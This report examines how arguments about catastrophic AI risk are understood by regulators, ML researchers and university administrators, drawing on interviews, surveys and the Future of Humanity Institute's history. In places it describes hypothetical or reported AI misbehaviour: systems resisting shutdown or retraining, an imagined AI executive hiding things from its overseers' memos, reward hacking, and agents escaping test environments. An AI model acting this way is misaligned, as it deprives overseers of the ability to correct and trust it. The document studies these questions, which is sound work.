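# How AI risk arguments are understood by regulators, legislators, university administrators and machine learning researchers

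## The arguments, the people who must judge them, and four ways they fail to connect

Some researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. AI safety researchers, many of whom work at AI companies or philanthropically funded institutes, study how this could happen and how to prevent it. They cannot prevent much on their own, because other people write the laws, award the grants and decide which work counts as science. Most of those people do not share the researchers' vocabulary or standards of evidence. In this report, an overseer is anyone with the power to fund, permit, regulate or review AI work, whether a legislator, regulator, university administrator or machine learning researcher.

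AI safety researchers have presented their arguments to regulators, legislators, university administrators and machine learning researchers, with mixed results. Some listeners misunderstood the claim, while others understood it and rejected it. Misunderstanding and disagreement are harder to tell apart than it might seem, and the remedy for one does not work for the other.

### The two arguments

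*Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, which the UK government published before the international AI summit it hosted in November 2023, sorts the risks into misuse, loss of control and societal harms. Arguments about catastrophe mostly concern the first two.

The misuse argument runs like this:

1. Some forms of mass harm, such as an engineered pandemic or an attack on a power grid, take skills that few people have.
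2. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, can supply a growing share of those skills to whoever asks.
3. Some people would do such harm if they could.
4. Safeguards will not stop all of them. Users find ways around a model's refusals, and nobody can recall a model once the public has downloaded it.
5. So more people become able to do great harm, and sooner or later one of them may succeed.

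Most of this is familiar, since governments already restrict dangerous materials and worry about who might want them. On step 3, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, cites the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, who had described rogue actors' interest in AI for reconnaissance, attack methods and biological weapons. Step 2 is the hard question. People already had textbooks and search engines, so the answer depends on uplift, which is how much better people do a harmful task with AI than without it.

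The loss-of-control argument asks for more:

1. Companies are building AI systems that pursue goals through long tasks with less and less supervision, and the systems keep getting more capable.
2. Developers do not write a system's goals down line by line. They train it by rewarding behaviour they like, and training can leave it with goals nobody intended that happen to produce good behaviour in tests. (Making a system pursue the goals its developers do intend is the problem of alignment.)
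3. Nearly any goal gives a system reason to gather resources and to keep running. A system with the wrong goals therefore has reason to resist correction, or to hide the need for it.
4. A capable enough system would succeed, and people could no longer correct it or shut it down.
5. A world that such a system arranges for its own ends may have no place for people. This is an existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

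The philosopher Nick Bostrom named step 3 instrumental convergence in 2012. The idea is that agents with very different goals converge on the same means. Suppose one system's goal is to prove theorems and another's is to sell shoes. Both do better with more computing power and more money. Neither can get anything done while it is off, so each has a reason to prevent a shutdown, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving. Each also has a reason to resist retraining. If engineers retrain the shoe-selling system to sell hats, it will sell fewer shoes, which is a loss according to its current goal.

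But the claim applies only to a system that plans ahead and has a goal that extends beyond its current task. A program that translates one sentence and stops has little use for extra money. The claim also gives only a reason to resist. Whether a system could resist successfully depends on its abilities, and step 4 needs its own support.

Many people reject the argument at that point. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) compares researchers who worry about extinction with researchers who worry about harms such as discrimination, and traces much of their disagreement to how likely they think it is that developers will eventually be able to build agents nobody can control. Those who worry about extinction generally expect this to happen, while their critics think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future, if not zero.

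The argument does not strictly require superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) thought it conceivable that systems could cause extinction without ever reaching human-level intelligence. They also wrote that AI at the time was too limited to pose that danger. By November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was writing about AI agents that had broken out of test environments and bypassed safeguards. Such incidents are relevant to whether systems escape their limits at all, but they fall far short of step 5.

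### Where the arguments grew up

The loss-of-control argument took its modern form among philosophers, notably at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and on online forums such as LessWrong, where people post essays and debate them in the comments. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, brought donors and recruits to the cause. AI companies later set up their own research teams, and people who came from these earlier groups brought their habits with them.

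One habit of AI safety researchers is to state a personal probability. A researcher asked how likely a catastrophe is may answer "10%", a figure known in the field as p(doom). It expresses a degree of belief, not a measured frequency. People who use such numbers every day know this, but an outsider who takes 10% for a measurement will ask to see the data.

Data are scarce because the event has no precedent, and a calculation in Critch and Krueger's paper shows how much that matters. Under Laplace's law of succession, a rule for estimating a chance from a track record, the chance of another occurrence after *s* occurrences in *n* trials is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Nature has not wiped out humanity in the past 100 centuries, so the formula gives 1/102, or just under 1%, for the next century. Critch and Krueger called this use of the rule naive, and they used it only to argue that an extinction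 this century would almost certainly be humanity's own doing. For a technology with no track record, *n* is zero and the formula gives one half, which is simply the assumption it started from. The case for AI risk therefore has to rest on mechanisms, analogies and thought experiments, such as Bostrom's AI that turns the planet into paperclips because it was told to make them. The example illustrates how a harmless-sounding goal can go wrong, but a listener who does not know the genre can easily take it for a forecast.

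A machine learning researcher who relied on the technical literature around 2020 could easily have missed the argument that AI poses an existential risk. That year, Critch and Krueger knew of no technical research agenda that discussed the risk explicitly and at length, and much of the thinking on it was still informal and non-technical. They blamed, among other things, the topic's origins as a science-fiction trope, which put some academics off. They also noticed that most of the relevant technical work applied to smaller problems too, so researchers tended to present it as a way to solve those. Company teams have since run many experiments, but they often publish on their employers' websites rather than in journals.

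Bristow and colleagues collected critics' complaints about AI risk arguments. Some were about the arguments themselves, which critics said gave probabilities without evidence, did not explain how AI would actually cause extinction, and relied on faulty analogies with nuclear weapons. Others were about the people making the arguments, whom critics saw as a narrow set from elite universities, with conflicts of interest among those who advised politicians. Bristow and colleagues presented the two camps as stereotypes and warned that real opinions do not divide so neatly. Researchers can answer the complaint about evidence with a better study, but that would not resolve a complaint about who paid for the study.

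### What an overseer needs in order to act

Legislators have to defend their positions to voters, colleagues and sometimes hostile interviewers. They also need a next step, such as adding a clause or calling a hearing. A probability of extinction gives them neither a defence nor a next step. The Commons committee's report is a fair example of what they can use. It lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, including the lack of any duty to report incidents and of any power to halt a deployment, and makes recommendations on each. Every item is open to dispute, but a government can act on each of them.

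Regulators work within powers granted by a legislature. They need a duty they can measure and a way to show that a firm fell short of it. Engineering standards for car electronics and aircraft software specify how much checking is enough. Frontier AI had no such standard when Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined one candidate, the safety case, in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, for a claim such as "deploying this system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". They studied a fragment of a safety case with seven components, all of which had to hold. For 95% confidence in the whole, a reader needed 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. With 95% confidence in each, confidence in the whole drops to about 70%. Barrett and colleagues allowed that an argument with several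 independent supports for the same claim might do better, but they expected a full safety case to be harder than their fragment.

Somebody also has to read these documents, and Britain reportedly has too few people to do it. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) reports that at least 13 UK regulators have remits that touch on AI. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that many regulators lack resources, powers and technical AI expertise. The shortage is uneven. In oral evidence for the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026), the communications regulator Ofcom reported having about 60 AI and machine learning experts. The chair of the Equality and Human Rights Commission, also giving evidence, said that its budget had been £17.1 million since 2012.

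Expertise alone would not have been enough, because the regulators' powers were also limited. Ofcom's witness explained that its powers over AI apply to deployment and particular uses, and none of the three regulators at the hearing could approve or refuse a new AI product in advance. An official who fully accepts that a model is dangerous inside the laboratory, before anyone deploys it, can therefore do very little. The UK's AI Security Institute has the technical staff, but it is not a regulator and depends on companies' voluntary cooperation.

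University administrators must ensure that an institute's hiring and finances comply with the rules and that outside assessors will recognise its output as scholarship, which forum posts generally are not. An institute can fail to meet these requirements even if its arguments about extinction are correct.

A machine learning researcher wants an experiment with a system, a comparison and a result that could have gone the other way. Philosophers' argument for instrumental convergence doesn't include one. Someone can test the argument by giving a model a reason to resist shutdown and recording what it does, but people then disagree about whether the set-up resembles anything real.

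### The deficit model

When an overseer hears the argument and does nothing, the speaker tends to conclude that the overseer has not understood, and to explain it again at greater length. Science communication researchers call the assumption behind this the deficit model, the idea that the public lacks knowledge and would agree with the experts if it had enough. Nerlich (2017), in *Digging for the roots of the deficit model*, traced the name to a draft paper that Brian Wynne wrote for a 1988 workshop in Lancaster, in which he attacked the idea. Nerlich also looked for people who had held it and had some trouble finding them. A 1985 Royal Society report is usually blamed, but it said better understanding would improve public decisions "not because the 'right' decisions would then be made" but because informed decisions tend to be better ones.

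The model has held up poorly, whoever believed it. The National Academies' *Communicating Science Effectively* (2017) gave four reasons. Science is seldom completely settled. Messages usually reach people through media and organisations, and people interpret them partly by how far they trust the source. Decisions also depend on values, so more facts may not change them. And a message that suits one audience may not suit another. Climate change is the standard example. Scientists had long tried to explain it, but in a Pew survey of October 2009, which *Communication Gap* cites, 75% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans saw solid evidence of warming. Knowledge is still relevant, though. Nerlich also mentions survey research from 1989 in which better-informed people tended to have more positive attitudes to science.

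The model fits AI risk even worse than it fitted climate change, where scientists had a well-supported finding to pass on. AI safety researchers have an argument made of contested steps, and some of the people who dispute those steps know as much about AI as the researchers do.

### Four failures

If "they need more information" will not do as a diagnosis, something finer has to replace it. Four things can go wrong between a speaker and an overseer:

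1. The overseer misreads the claim and responds to something the speaker did not say. A clearer statement should change the response.
2. The overseer understands the claim but judges it by another evidence standard, that is, by a different rule about what an audience requires before it will act, such as peer review, a control group or a past incident. Further explanation will not help, though a different kind of study might.
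3. The overseer distrusts the speaker, perhaps because of who employs them or what they stand to gain. The same words from someone else might fare better.
4. The overseer understands the claim and rejects it on the merits.

Officials have some choice about what evidence they require. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended that policymakers use evidence from modelling, simulations and adversarial testing as well as observed harms. Two officials may understand an argument equally well and still disagree about whether to act on a risk that has not yet hurt anyone, because one accepts such evidence and the other requires a past incident.

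Rejection on the merits is on the list because it looks to the speaker like the other failures, but it is not a failure of communication. The overseer may think step 4 of the loss-of-control argument is false, or may accept the whole chain as possible and still prefer to spend the money on people whom AI is harming now. The National Academies committee declined to treat inaction as proof of a communication problem. An audience that understands the science, considers it and then does something else may see no problem. Whether the communicator has a problem depends on whether the aim was to inform or to persuade. Calling every refusal a misunderstanding also assumes that the disputed argument is correct.

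Not every dismissal qualifies, however. Bristow and colleagues also report the opposite complaint, that critics use pejoratives instead of arguments. A reasonable test is whether the overseer can state the argument in terms its proponents would accept and then identify the step that fails. The record often has too little detail to apply this test. An overseer who calls the risk "speculative" may have misunderstood the argument, may want experimental evidence, may suspect the speaker of marketing, or may have thought the argument through and found it weak.

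### When officials use expert advice

David Cash and colleagues concluded in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) that expert knowledge is more likely to have an effect when its audience finds it credible, relevant and legitimate at the same time. They drew on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, a later paper on crisis warnings.

*Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, a companion working paper by Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), defines the terms. Information is relevant (the paper's word is "salient") when it bears on a choice the audience faces and arrives in time. It is credible when the audience thinks it plausible and technically adequate. It is legitimate when the people who produced it were fair and took other people's interests and concerns into account. Advice can fail by falling short on any one of these. The Global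 Biodiversity Assessment, a large scientific review, was largely ignored because it did not address the questions that mattered to its intended readers, the parties to the biodiversity convention.

Credibility and legitimacy correspond fairly well to evidence standards and distrust, but relevance has no exact counterpart among the four failures. An overseer can understand an argument, believe it and trust the speaker, yet have no decision to apply it to, as with the regulator whose powers begin at deployment. From outside this looks like indifference, so it helps to check what an overseer could have done before drawing conclusions from their silence.

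The conditions also conflict with each other. Cash and colleagues observed that non-experts often judge credibility by who took part in the work and which organisations backed it. A researcher at an AI company gains credibility from having seen the systems up close, but loses some because the firm that sells them pays their salary. An academic with no such tie may never have had access to the newest model.

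Their cases came from water management, farming, fisheries and El Niño forecasting. In some of these fields, experts can earn trust over time because users see whether the forecasts were right. A farmer who hears that the rains will fail finds out within the year. Nobody can build up a record of correct extinction forecasts, so AI safety researchers have to earn trust through smaller predictions or rely on the backing of people who are already trusted.

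## Machine learning researchers: what interviews and surveys found

Machine learning researchers review AI safety researchers' papers and can check the technical steps in their arguments. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, presented the loss-of-control argument to 97 machine learning researchers in individual interviews. Later surveys reached more people but asked each of them less. Together, the interviews and surveys can be used to examine one possible explanation for scepticism in the field, that the sceptics have never properly encountered the argument.

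### The 2022 interviews

According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates chose 92 of the researchers at random from 2021 submissions to NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and another five on recommendation. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (Gates, 2022) describes 11 of the interviews, in which researchers who had replied to a cold email were paid to talk over Zoom for 40 to 60 minutes.

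Gates asked whether AI would ever become general enough to do all current human jobs and, if so, when. Gates then described an imaginary AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting people or causing side effects. Engineers struggle to express such goals mathematically, Gates explained, so a very capable AI may pursue something other than what its makers wanted. Gates asked whether the researcher found that argument convincing and the prospect dangerous. In the next part of the scenario, the chief executive notices that its plans fail whenever people shut it down, and it starts leaving things out of the memos it writes for their approval. Gates asked about the argument, elsewhere called instrumental convergence, that such systems would have an incentive to avoid being switched off or limited.

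Three-quarters of the researchers said at some point that advanced AI would arrive eventually. Among the 22% who thought it never would, the most common reason was that they could not see it happening based on current progress. This objection reflects the state of AI at the time, when Gates used the language model GPT-3 as an example.

Researchers were split on the two arguments. Of the 95 who responded to the alignment question, 55 accepted the argument at some point, as did 55 of the 91 who responded on shutdown. These figures slightly overstate support, because a single "valid" anywhere in the conversation counted as acceptance. On the alignment question, 58 people called the argument invalid at some point, so at least 18 gave both answers. People thinking aloud about something new tend to do that, so a firm count of believers and sceptics is rather artificial.

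According to *Interviews*, the most common objections to the alignment argument were that developers would solve such problems as part of their normal work, that "humans have alignment problems too", that companies would test systems before releasing them, that nobody would write an objective with such consequences, and that "perfect alignment is not needed". Against the shutdown argument, researchers mostly replied that designers would choose a training objective that avoided the problem, or that people or other AI systems would monitor the system. Seventeen researchers said they worried more about misuse.

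Some of these replies may rest on a misreading. A researcher who says that nobody would design a system to resist shutdown may have missed the claim that almost any long-term goal gives a system an incentive to resist, even if nobody designs it to. But the researcher may also mean that developers can train the incentive away, which would address the argument. The replies about testing and oversight engage with the argument directly, by predicting how companies will behave and how well checks will work.

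Gates discussed working on alignment with 55 of the researchers, and 13 expressed some interest. Almost all of those 13 said they would need to learn more, or would need a more specific research question or some incentive. Some of the uninterested researchers said they would need to see examples of the problem in existing systems.

### The follow-up

Five to six months later the project emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to do something new at work.

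About 45% of the researchers who had accepted the alignment argument reported an effect, compared with about 60% of those who had not. The email had no question about what the effect was, so it could have been a new worry, a new doubt or simply the memory of an interesting hour. None of the 13 researchers who had expressed interest in alignment research reported doing anything new.

Gates also had no control group. Measuring the arguments' effect would have required a second group of researchers who had an equally long, friendly and well-paid conversation about something else and then answered the same email. Some would surely have reported a lasting effect too, if only because AI kept advancing in the meantime.

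Gates also thought that the relationship between interviewer and researcher affected how open the researcher was, "separate from the persuasiveness of the arguments", and that the interviewer's friendliness, knowledge of AI and Stanford post had probably helped. A different interviewer with the same script might have got different answers. Gates also tended not to ask people who seemed unmoved whether they had changed their minds, so the figure of 24 out of 58 who said they had is probably too high. The interviews are good evidence of what researchers say when someone spends an hour going through the argument with them, but weak evidence that doing so changes anything.

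### A survey of 111 experts

Severin Field based the survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) on these interviews. Field used a language model to extract objections from 42 of the transcripts and turned the most common into nine statements, which respondents rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field emailed 1,090 people. Most had written NeurIPS papers, and the rest were PhD students, LinkedIn contacts and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the work. About one in ten replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked in AI safety.

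| Statement | All, % agreeing | Safety researchers, mean | Academics, mean | Industry, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 43 | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35 | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51 | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77 | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

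Field found that the answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off and that the risks are overstated. They also wanted advanced AI sooner. The "uncontrollable agent" cluster included the beliefs that self-preservation drives will emerge and that researchers should worry about catastrophe. Because these are clusters of statements, one person can agree with some from each. The 77% who said technical researchers should be concerned (78% in the paper's abstract) must overlap with the 43% who called the risks overstated, and the two views are compatible, since a person can think a danger is exaggerated and still want somebody to work on it.

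Respondents also rated how well they knew various terms. According to the abstract, 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but the results section shows that 21% knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. Even among academics, 30% had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard of it. People who knew the terms were less likely to hold the "tool" beliefs. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

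Field concluded that scepticism may come "more from unfamiliarity with alignment literature than fundamental disagreement". If so, AI safety researchers could address it mainly by teaching sceptics about that literature.

### Does unfamiliarity explain low concern?

Researchers who were more familiar with instrumental convergence were somewhat less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for about 5% of the variation in that view, which is a weaker link than the conclusion suggests.

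A handful of safety researchers could produce most of that correlation. Their nine average scores are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that the averages come from seven people. They know the vocabulary from their work, and they strongly reject the "overstated" statement. If they average 3.5 on Field's 0-to-4 familiarity scale, and familiarity and concern are unrelated among everyone else, the spread of answers Field reports would still give a correlation of roughly −0.19 across the whole sample. Recalculating without the safety researchers would show how much of the correlation remains among other machine learning researchers.

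Researchers can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Half of the respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge in advanced AI, although most did not know the phrase "instrumental convergence". In Gates's sample, 30 people who had not heard of AI alignment accepted the alignment argument, roughly half of those new to the term. Acceptance was only somewhat higher, at just under two-thirds, among those who knew it.

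Even a solid correlation between unfamiliarity and low concern would not show which causes the other. Researchers may be unconcerned because nobody has shown them the argument. Low concern may also explain the unfamiliarity, because few people read up on a danger they think is imaginary. Selection could explain both, since a student who is already worried may join a safety fellowship and learn the vocabulary there, and a worried NeurIPS author is more likely to answer an email on the subject.

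Workplace culture and career choice may help explain why some researchers are both more familiar with AI risk arguments and more concerned about them. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI that improves AI. Those at leading companies said colleagues discussed the risks regularly and managers encouraged it. In academia, one PhD student said, raising the topic could get a person treated as "a bit of a crackpot". The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers, even though the study had sought out academics who had published on AI that improves itself. Some participants noted that firm believers tend to move from universities to the companies, and sceptics added that companies have investors to impress. Ten of the 25 were recruited through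 personal networks and recommendations, so the numbers are weak evidence about researchers in general.

Field's survey included a small experiment in which each respondent read a randomly assigned passage: the AI researcher Stuart Russell on alignment, Bill Joy's older warning about technology, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or, for comparison, a *Wired* article that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly, but no passage had a statistically significant effect. This is some evidence against the idea that a few pages of explanation are enough to persuade people, but it supports little beyond that, because only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per passage, and a five-minute text is a poor substitute for knowing the literature. One reader wanted different evidence rather than a clearer explanation, complaining that there was "no evidence, just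 the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

A better test would invite a random sample of conference authors to a paid course without naming its subject, then randomly assign participants to study either the case for AI risk and the best objections to it, or an unrelated topic for the same hours with the same teachers. Everyone would report their level of concern before the course, just after it and six months later. If unfamiliarity causes low concern, the first group should become more worried than the second. If low concern or selection produced the correlation, the first group would learn the vocabulary but stay about as worried. Detecting a modest difference, about a third of the usual spread in answers, would require around 175 people in each group to stay to the end.

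The course should also test whether people can restate the argument to its proponents' satisfaction. Someone who passes and remains unconcerned has not misunderstood.

### An informed rejection

The philosopher David Thorstad would pass. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, takes the argument as one of its proponents, Joe Carlsmith, set it out, and then says where he thinks it breaks. He separates three claims that usually travel together:

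1. **Goal realization.** Some things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
2. **Goal pursuit.** A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
3. **Catastrophic goal pursuit.** They would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Most of the reasoning offered for the loss-of-control argument supports only the claim that power would help AI systems achieve many goals. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Proponents also have to show that AI systems would care so little about disempowering humanity that they would do it to gain power.

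Proponents usually answer that training can leave a system with the wrong goals, and Thorstad accepts this to a degree. In one experiment, a system rewarded for having few visibly dry tomato plants put a bucket over its head. In another, a system that had learned to open chests with keys hoarded the keys. But a system that slightly overvalues green tea is also misaligned, and it isn't dangerous. Thorstad argues that the documented failures are mild, that many come from very simple systems, and that language models understand instructions far better than those systems do. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if told to cure cancer as fast as possible, the reply was no, with sensible reasons.

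That last piece of evidence is weak because the refusal shows only that a model can give the right answer in conversation, while the argument is about what a more capable system would do over a long task. Thorstad himself notes that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would have no reason to announce it.

He is on firmer ground with the mathematics. Alexander Turner and colleagues published theorems in 2021 that seem to show that most goals favour seeking power. Their model agent moves between states, each with a reward *R*, and discounts later rewards by a factor *γ* between 0 and 1. They define the power of a state *s* as

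Power(*s*, *γ*) = ((1 − *γ*) / *γ*) × E[*V*\*(*s*, *γ*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\* is the largest total discounted reward the agent could collect starting from *s*, and E is the average over the reward functions it might have. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as *γ* approaches 1. Turner and colleagues proved that, under most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states, a state with more options has at least as much power as one with fewer. They also proved that moves which keep options open tend to be best.

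Shutdown leaves an agent with a single option, staying off. Suppose a very patient agent can either switch off or go to a room where it can settle in either of two states, and these three outcomes are worth 3, 2 and 1 to it in some order. Being off is worth 3 in only two of the six possible orders, so in the other four the agent does better by avoiding shutdown. The proportion of orders that favor avoiding shutdown rises with the number of states in the room.

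Thorstad objects that agents do not get their goals at random. He would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her. If his values were randomly shuffled across everything he could do to her, including blackmail and murder, most of the resulting people would be criminals. That does not mean he only narrowly avoided becoming one, because he did not get his values by random shuffling when he was growing up, and AI systems do not get theirs that way in training.

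He also imagines replacing the "off" state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By Turner's theorem, most agents would then tend to go there, so the danger would be easy to fix. A proponent could reply that a clever agent would see that Dreamland amounts to being switched off, but if so, counting states is not a good guide to what such an agent would do. Besides, "power" in the theorems means being well placed to achieve one's own goals, whatever they are, and those could include helping people.

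The point about shuffling is the most damaging criticism because it applies to any argument that relies on counting possible goals without an account of how training selects among them. It leaves open the factual question of which goals training produces. Thorstad claims only that the leading arguments fail to establish catastrophic goal pursuit, and he thinks the attention governments give the risk calls for a stronger case. A legislator could accept all his criticisms and still want precautions because nobody has ruled out the danger.

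His paper shows that some people understand the AI risk arguments and still reject them, but not that this is common among machine learning researchers. Gates found that most of the randomly chosen interviewees had given the subject little thought, and that their objections were generally less developed than those of the hand-picked experts.

### Which premises divide the two sides

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to find out where people who have thought about AI risk for years still disagree. They first posted their study, *Why They Disagree*, in December 2025 and revised it in September 2026. They used several language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI between 2018 and 2026 into conclusions and premises. On existential risk, they found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones, paired them, and looked in each pair for the root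 disagreements, those that would remain if the speakers settled everything else. They then compared how often each kind of premise was at the root of a disagreement with how often speakers used it.

| Kind of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share expected from use |
|---|---|---|
| Causal (what leads to what) | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current fact | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Value | 11.1% | 16.6% |

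The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, and they broadly agree about what AI can do now. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with defences keeping pace and many good systems containing the bad ones. Yampolskiy expects systems that go on improving and modifying themselves, and he points out that nobody gets a second chance after an extinction. Koçak and colleagues describe the wider debate as one between design and emergence. Optimists see AI as a product whose makers decide its goals, while pessimists see it as a process that develops in ways its makers cannot foresee. Field drew a similar distinction between "tool" and "agent" from quite different material.

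Podcast guests are not a representative sample of machine learning researchers, and people sometimes argue in public from premises other than their real reasons. The language models also had to fill in unstated premises for about three-quarters of the conclusions. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196 of them. This is better evidence that the extraction was accurate than that the later step correctly identified which disagreements were at the root.

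If the result holds, defining terms is mostly wasted effort, and so is stressing how terrible extinction would be, since the optimists already agree that it would be. Experiments on how training shapes a system's goals could change some people's minds about the causal premises. Whether the world could recover from a serious failure is harder to study, because the decisive test would be such a failure, which everybody wants to avoid.

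### How worried the field is

Newer and larger surveys give very different pictures of the field, mainly because their questions differ. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in June and July 2024 with the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, while 4% named alignment and control, 11% malicious use, 10% misuse and 9% misinformation. One respondent feared what people would do with "way more 'stupid' AI", not a rogue superintelligence.

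A year earlier, the research group AI Impacts had surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and asked for probabilities. The 1,321 who answered one question about human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The two results are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5%, which would be alarming in any other industry, and still worry most about fake news, which is already here.

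O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for probabilities at all, saying it treats researchers as forecasters with privileged knowledge and hides how uncertain and divided they are. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, from October 2025, defends the method by pointing out that respondents got differently worded extinction questions at random and that the median was 5% or 10% each time. This answers the objection that one odd wording produced the number, but it does not show that people who build AI systems can predict extinction well. The open question is also limited, because someone who may name only one worry cannot show how seriously they take the second.

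O'Donovan and colleagues also criticise the deficit model, which attributes public mistrust to a lack of knowledge. Field explains machine learning researchers' scepticism in the same way.

Survey results depend on who answers as well as on what they are asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to a discussion at Harvard University gave a mean of 50.5% on a similar extinction question before the event began. They had chosen to attend, and the wording and the year also differed. Self-selection is a milder problem in the researcher surveys. About nine in ten of the people Field emailed, and more than nine in ten of those O'Donovan and colleagues invited, did not reply, and nobody knows whether they were less worried than those who did or just busier.

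## Oxford University and the Future of Humanity Institute

University administrators decide whether people who study the risk of human extinction from AI get contracts, offices and permission to accept grants, but they rarely have to judge the risk themselves. The University of Oxford made these decisions from 2005 to 2024 for the Future of Humanity Institute, where Nick Bostrom and his colleagues established existential risk as an academic subject. The Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute, froze its hiring and fundraising in 2020, and the university closed it on 16 April 2024. Former staff have described at length what went wrong, but the university has published only a few sentences, so nearly all the evidence comes from people who worked for the institute or sympathised with it.

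### From a three-year project to 40 staff

The journalist Tom Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, traces the institute's beginnings to James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005. A small part of that paid for Bostrom and a few researchers for three years. One of those researchers, Anders Sandberg, recalled in the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), that they felt obliged to write "academically legible" papers, meaning ones that other academics would recognise as scholarship. Some of the papers were on less relevant topics that brought in funding. The institute had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom and had produced 40 journal papers and five books by July 2007.

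Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) began as one chapter of a book about catastrophic risks. It became a bestseller, and the institute then received much more money. Open Philanthropy, a foundation inspired by effective altruism, gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The 2018 donation was the largest in the faculty's history at the time. Just before the pandemic, the institute had about 40 staff, plus interns and visitors. The new money came with few conditions, so researchers had less need to publish in journals. Each new contract also created work for the faculty's administrators.

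### Two currencies

Niel Bowerman, the institute's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty valued peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals that other academics cite, while the institute valued "cool ideas that could improve the world".

Peer review helps a faculty judge work that its own members cannot assess. A specialist in Aristotle may not be able to tell whether a paper on pandemics or neural networks is sound, but can see that a respected journal accepted it. (Members of the US Congress have also complained about a lack of peer review in AI safety research.) The institute valued ideas that improved the world, and nobody can tell within a three-year contract whether an idea has done that. Bostrom kept a running score of the institute's progress on a whiteboard and told Ough, presumably as a joke, that its workings were "shrouded in mystery". A faculty could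 hardly cite such a score in a report.

Journal publications are a poor measure of some useful work, because a new question may have no agreed method and few qualified reviewers. Owain Evans and two of the institute's research scholars built a test of whether language models give truthful answers, and major AI developers still use it. A computer science department would know how to evaluate that work, but a philosophy faculty might not.

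Some of the institute's research never reached outsiders. Ough's *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025), a chapter of his book on people who work to prevent catastrophes, reports that in 2019 staff listed threats to the institute's survival in a shared document and voted on them. The worry that too much research stayed in private Google documents got ten votes, and no suggestion got more than 15. Many people also predicted some version of "administrative headwinds", including a hiring freeze.

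The two sides also disagreed about hiring. Bostrom described a faculty that hires someone to teach ancient philosophy and, 40 years later, hires a successor to teach the same thing. He wanted to move between topics and take chances on unusual people. Sandberg wrote that the institute offered contracts of two or three years and extended perhaps 30% of them. He also found it nearly impossible to arrange senior appointments for people whose home discipline was not philosophy. By then the institute employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers.

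### 308 emails

One of the institute's administrators invented a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails. Getting one small grant into the institute's account took that much work after both the funder and the university had approved it. At three minutes an email, one Oxford is about two working days.

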